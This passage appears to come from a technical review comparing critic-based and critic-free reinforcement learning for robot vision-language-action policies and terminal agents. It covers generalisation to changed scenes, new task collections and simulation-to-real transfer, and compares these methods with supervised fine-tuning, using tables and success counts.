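| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Flow-SDE with ordinary critic | 90.9 | 49.3 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | π-StepNFT | 85.4 | 59.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Flow-SDE with WCM | 91.9 | 64.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | GRPO | 94.1 | 60.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | PPO with ordinary critic | 97.7 | 77.1 |
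| OpenVLA-OFT | PPO with WCM | 99.0 | 77.9 |

With $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, the method without a critic beat the one with an ordinary critic by about 10 points in changed scenes. With OpenVLA-OFT, PPO, which uses an ordinary critic, beat GRPO, which has no critic, by 16.5 points. The algorithms differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the critic's effect, but together they contradict a general rule that critics hurt generalisation.

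### Training the critic to predict what comes next

Fei and colleagues argue that a single image often isn't enough to judge a robot's prospects, because it doesn't show how things are moving. Their critic receives several recent images and learns to predict the features of the next one as well as the return. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{value}} + w\,\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}},$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the prediction task. Simply giving an ordinary critic more images didn't reliably help. Changing $w$ moved success in changed scenes by up to 10.6 points but success in familiar scenes by only 2.7, and both were best with $w$ between 0.3 and 0.5.

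On real robots, a critic that estimated value from a single image gave high values to positions near the table, because successful grasps of cloth happen at table height. Training then led the robot to push its gripper into the tabletop until the motors stalled. With the new critic, the robot moved smoothly and folded a cloth in 38 of 50 attempts, compared with 29 for the standard critic.

The new critic beat Flow-SDE's ordinary critic by 12 and 15 points in changed scenes. Its lead over ordinary PPO with OpenVLA-OFT was only 0.8 points, about the size of the reported error. The researchers saw no late decline during its first 500 training steps, but they don't claim it is immune to overfitting.

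Combining several critics may also help. In *ALOE* (2026), another study of robot policies, using four value estimates instead of two and combining them pessimistically improved success in unfamiliar conditions.

### Does reinforcement learning transfer better than imitation?

Comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy demonstrations, usually do not vary the critic. Better transfer after reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that the critic helped.

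Wei and colleagues' terminal experiment does vary the critic, and it tests whether a language agent's skills carry over to other collections of tasks. The agents trained on a collection called TMax-15K. These are the scores with the largest batches, in per cent:

| Agent | New TMax tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | TB-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0 | 9.6 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 70.8 | 22.6 | 55.2 |
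| PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | 69.7 | 21.6 | 56.5 |
| PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ | 69.5 | 22.8 | 54.3 |

Scores on the two outside benchmarks roughly doubled, with or without a critic. With batches of 512, PPO at $\alpha = 1.5$ led GRPO by only 0.8 points on new TMax tasks but by 5.9 on the average of the outside benchmarks. With batches of 128, its lead was larger on the TMax tasks. The results therefore don't consistently show that the critic affects transfer differently from performance on new TMax tasks. All the tasks involve typing commands in a terminal, so the gains may not extend to browsing the web or playing a game. The experiment also has no agent trained by supervised fine-tuning for comparison.

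*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites RL4VLA, a 2025 study of robot policies that follow written instructions. In unfamiliar conditions, reinforcement learning reached about 75% success and supervised fine-tuning about 55%. In familiar conditions, the figures were 94% and 78%. Success therefore fell by about 19 points after reinforcement learning and 23 after fine-tuning, so most of the advantage in unfamiliar conditions was already present in familiar ones. In the 2026 paper's repeat of the experiment, stopping fine-tuning early gave a stronger policy than the published fine-tuned policy, but it still scored below reinforcement learning.

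Fei and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training on more demonstrations, using LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout and instructions of simulated tasks. Policies that learned by reinforcement after seeing one demonstration per task scored 73% to 74% overall, while those that saw 50 demonstrations per task scored 71% to 73%. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the need for demonstrations. It didn't help with every change. On altered instructions, one policy scored 65.0% after reinforcement learning, while the version trained on 50 demonstrations scored 73.8%.

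They also moved policies from simulation to a real robot. A policy fine-tuned on 16,800 simulated demonstrations failed to pick up any object in 75 attempts. After further reinforcement learning in simulation, it succeeded in 20, although the extra training also gave it more simulated experience. A policy fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations with a carrot succeeded in 19 of 75 attempts, and reinforcement learning in simulation raised this to 28. Successes with bananas and peppers rose from 6 to 17 out of 50, while successes with the carrot fell from 13 to 11 out of 25.
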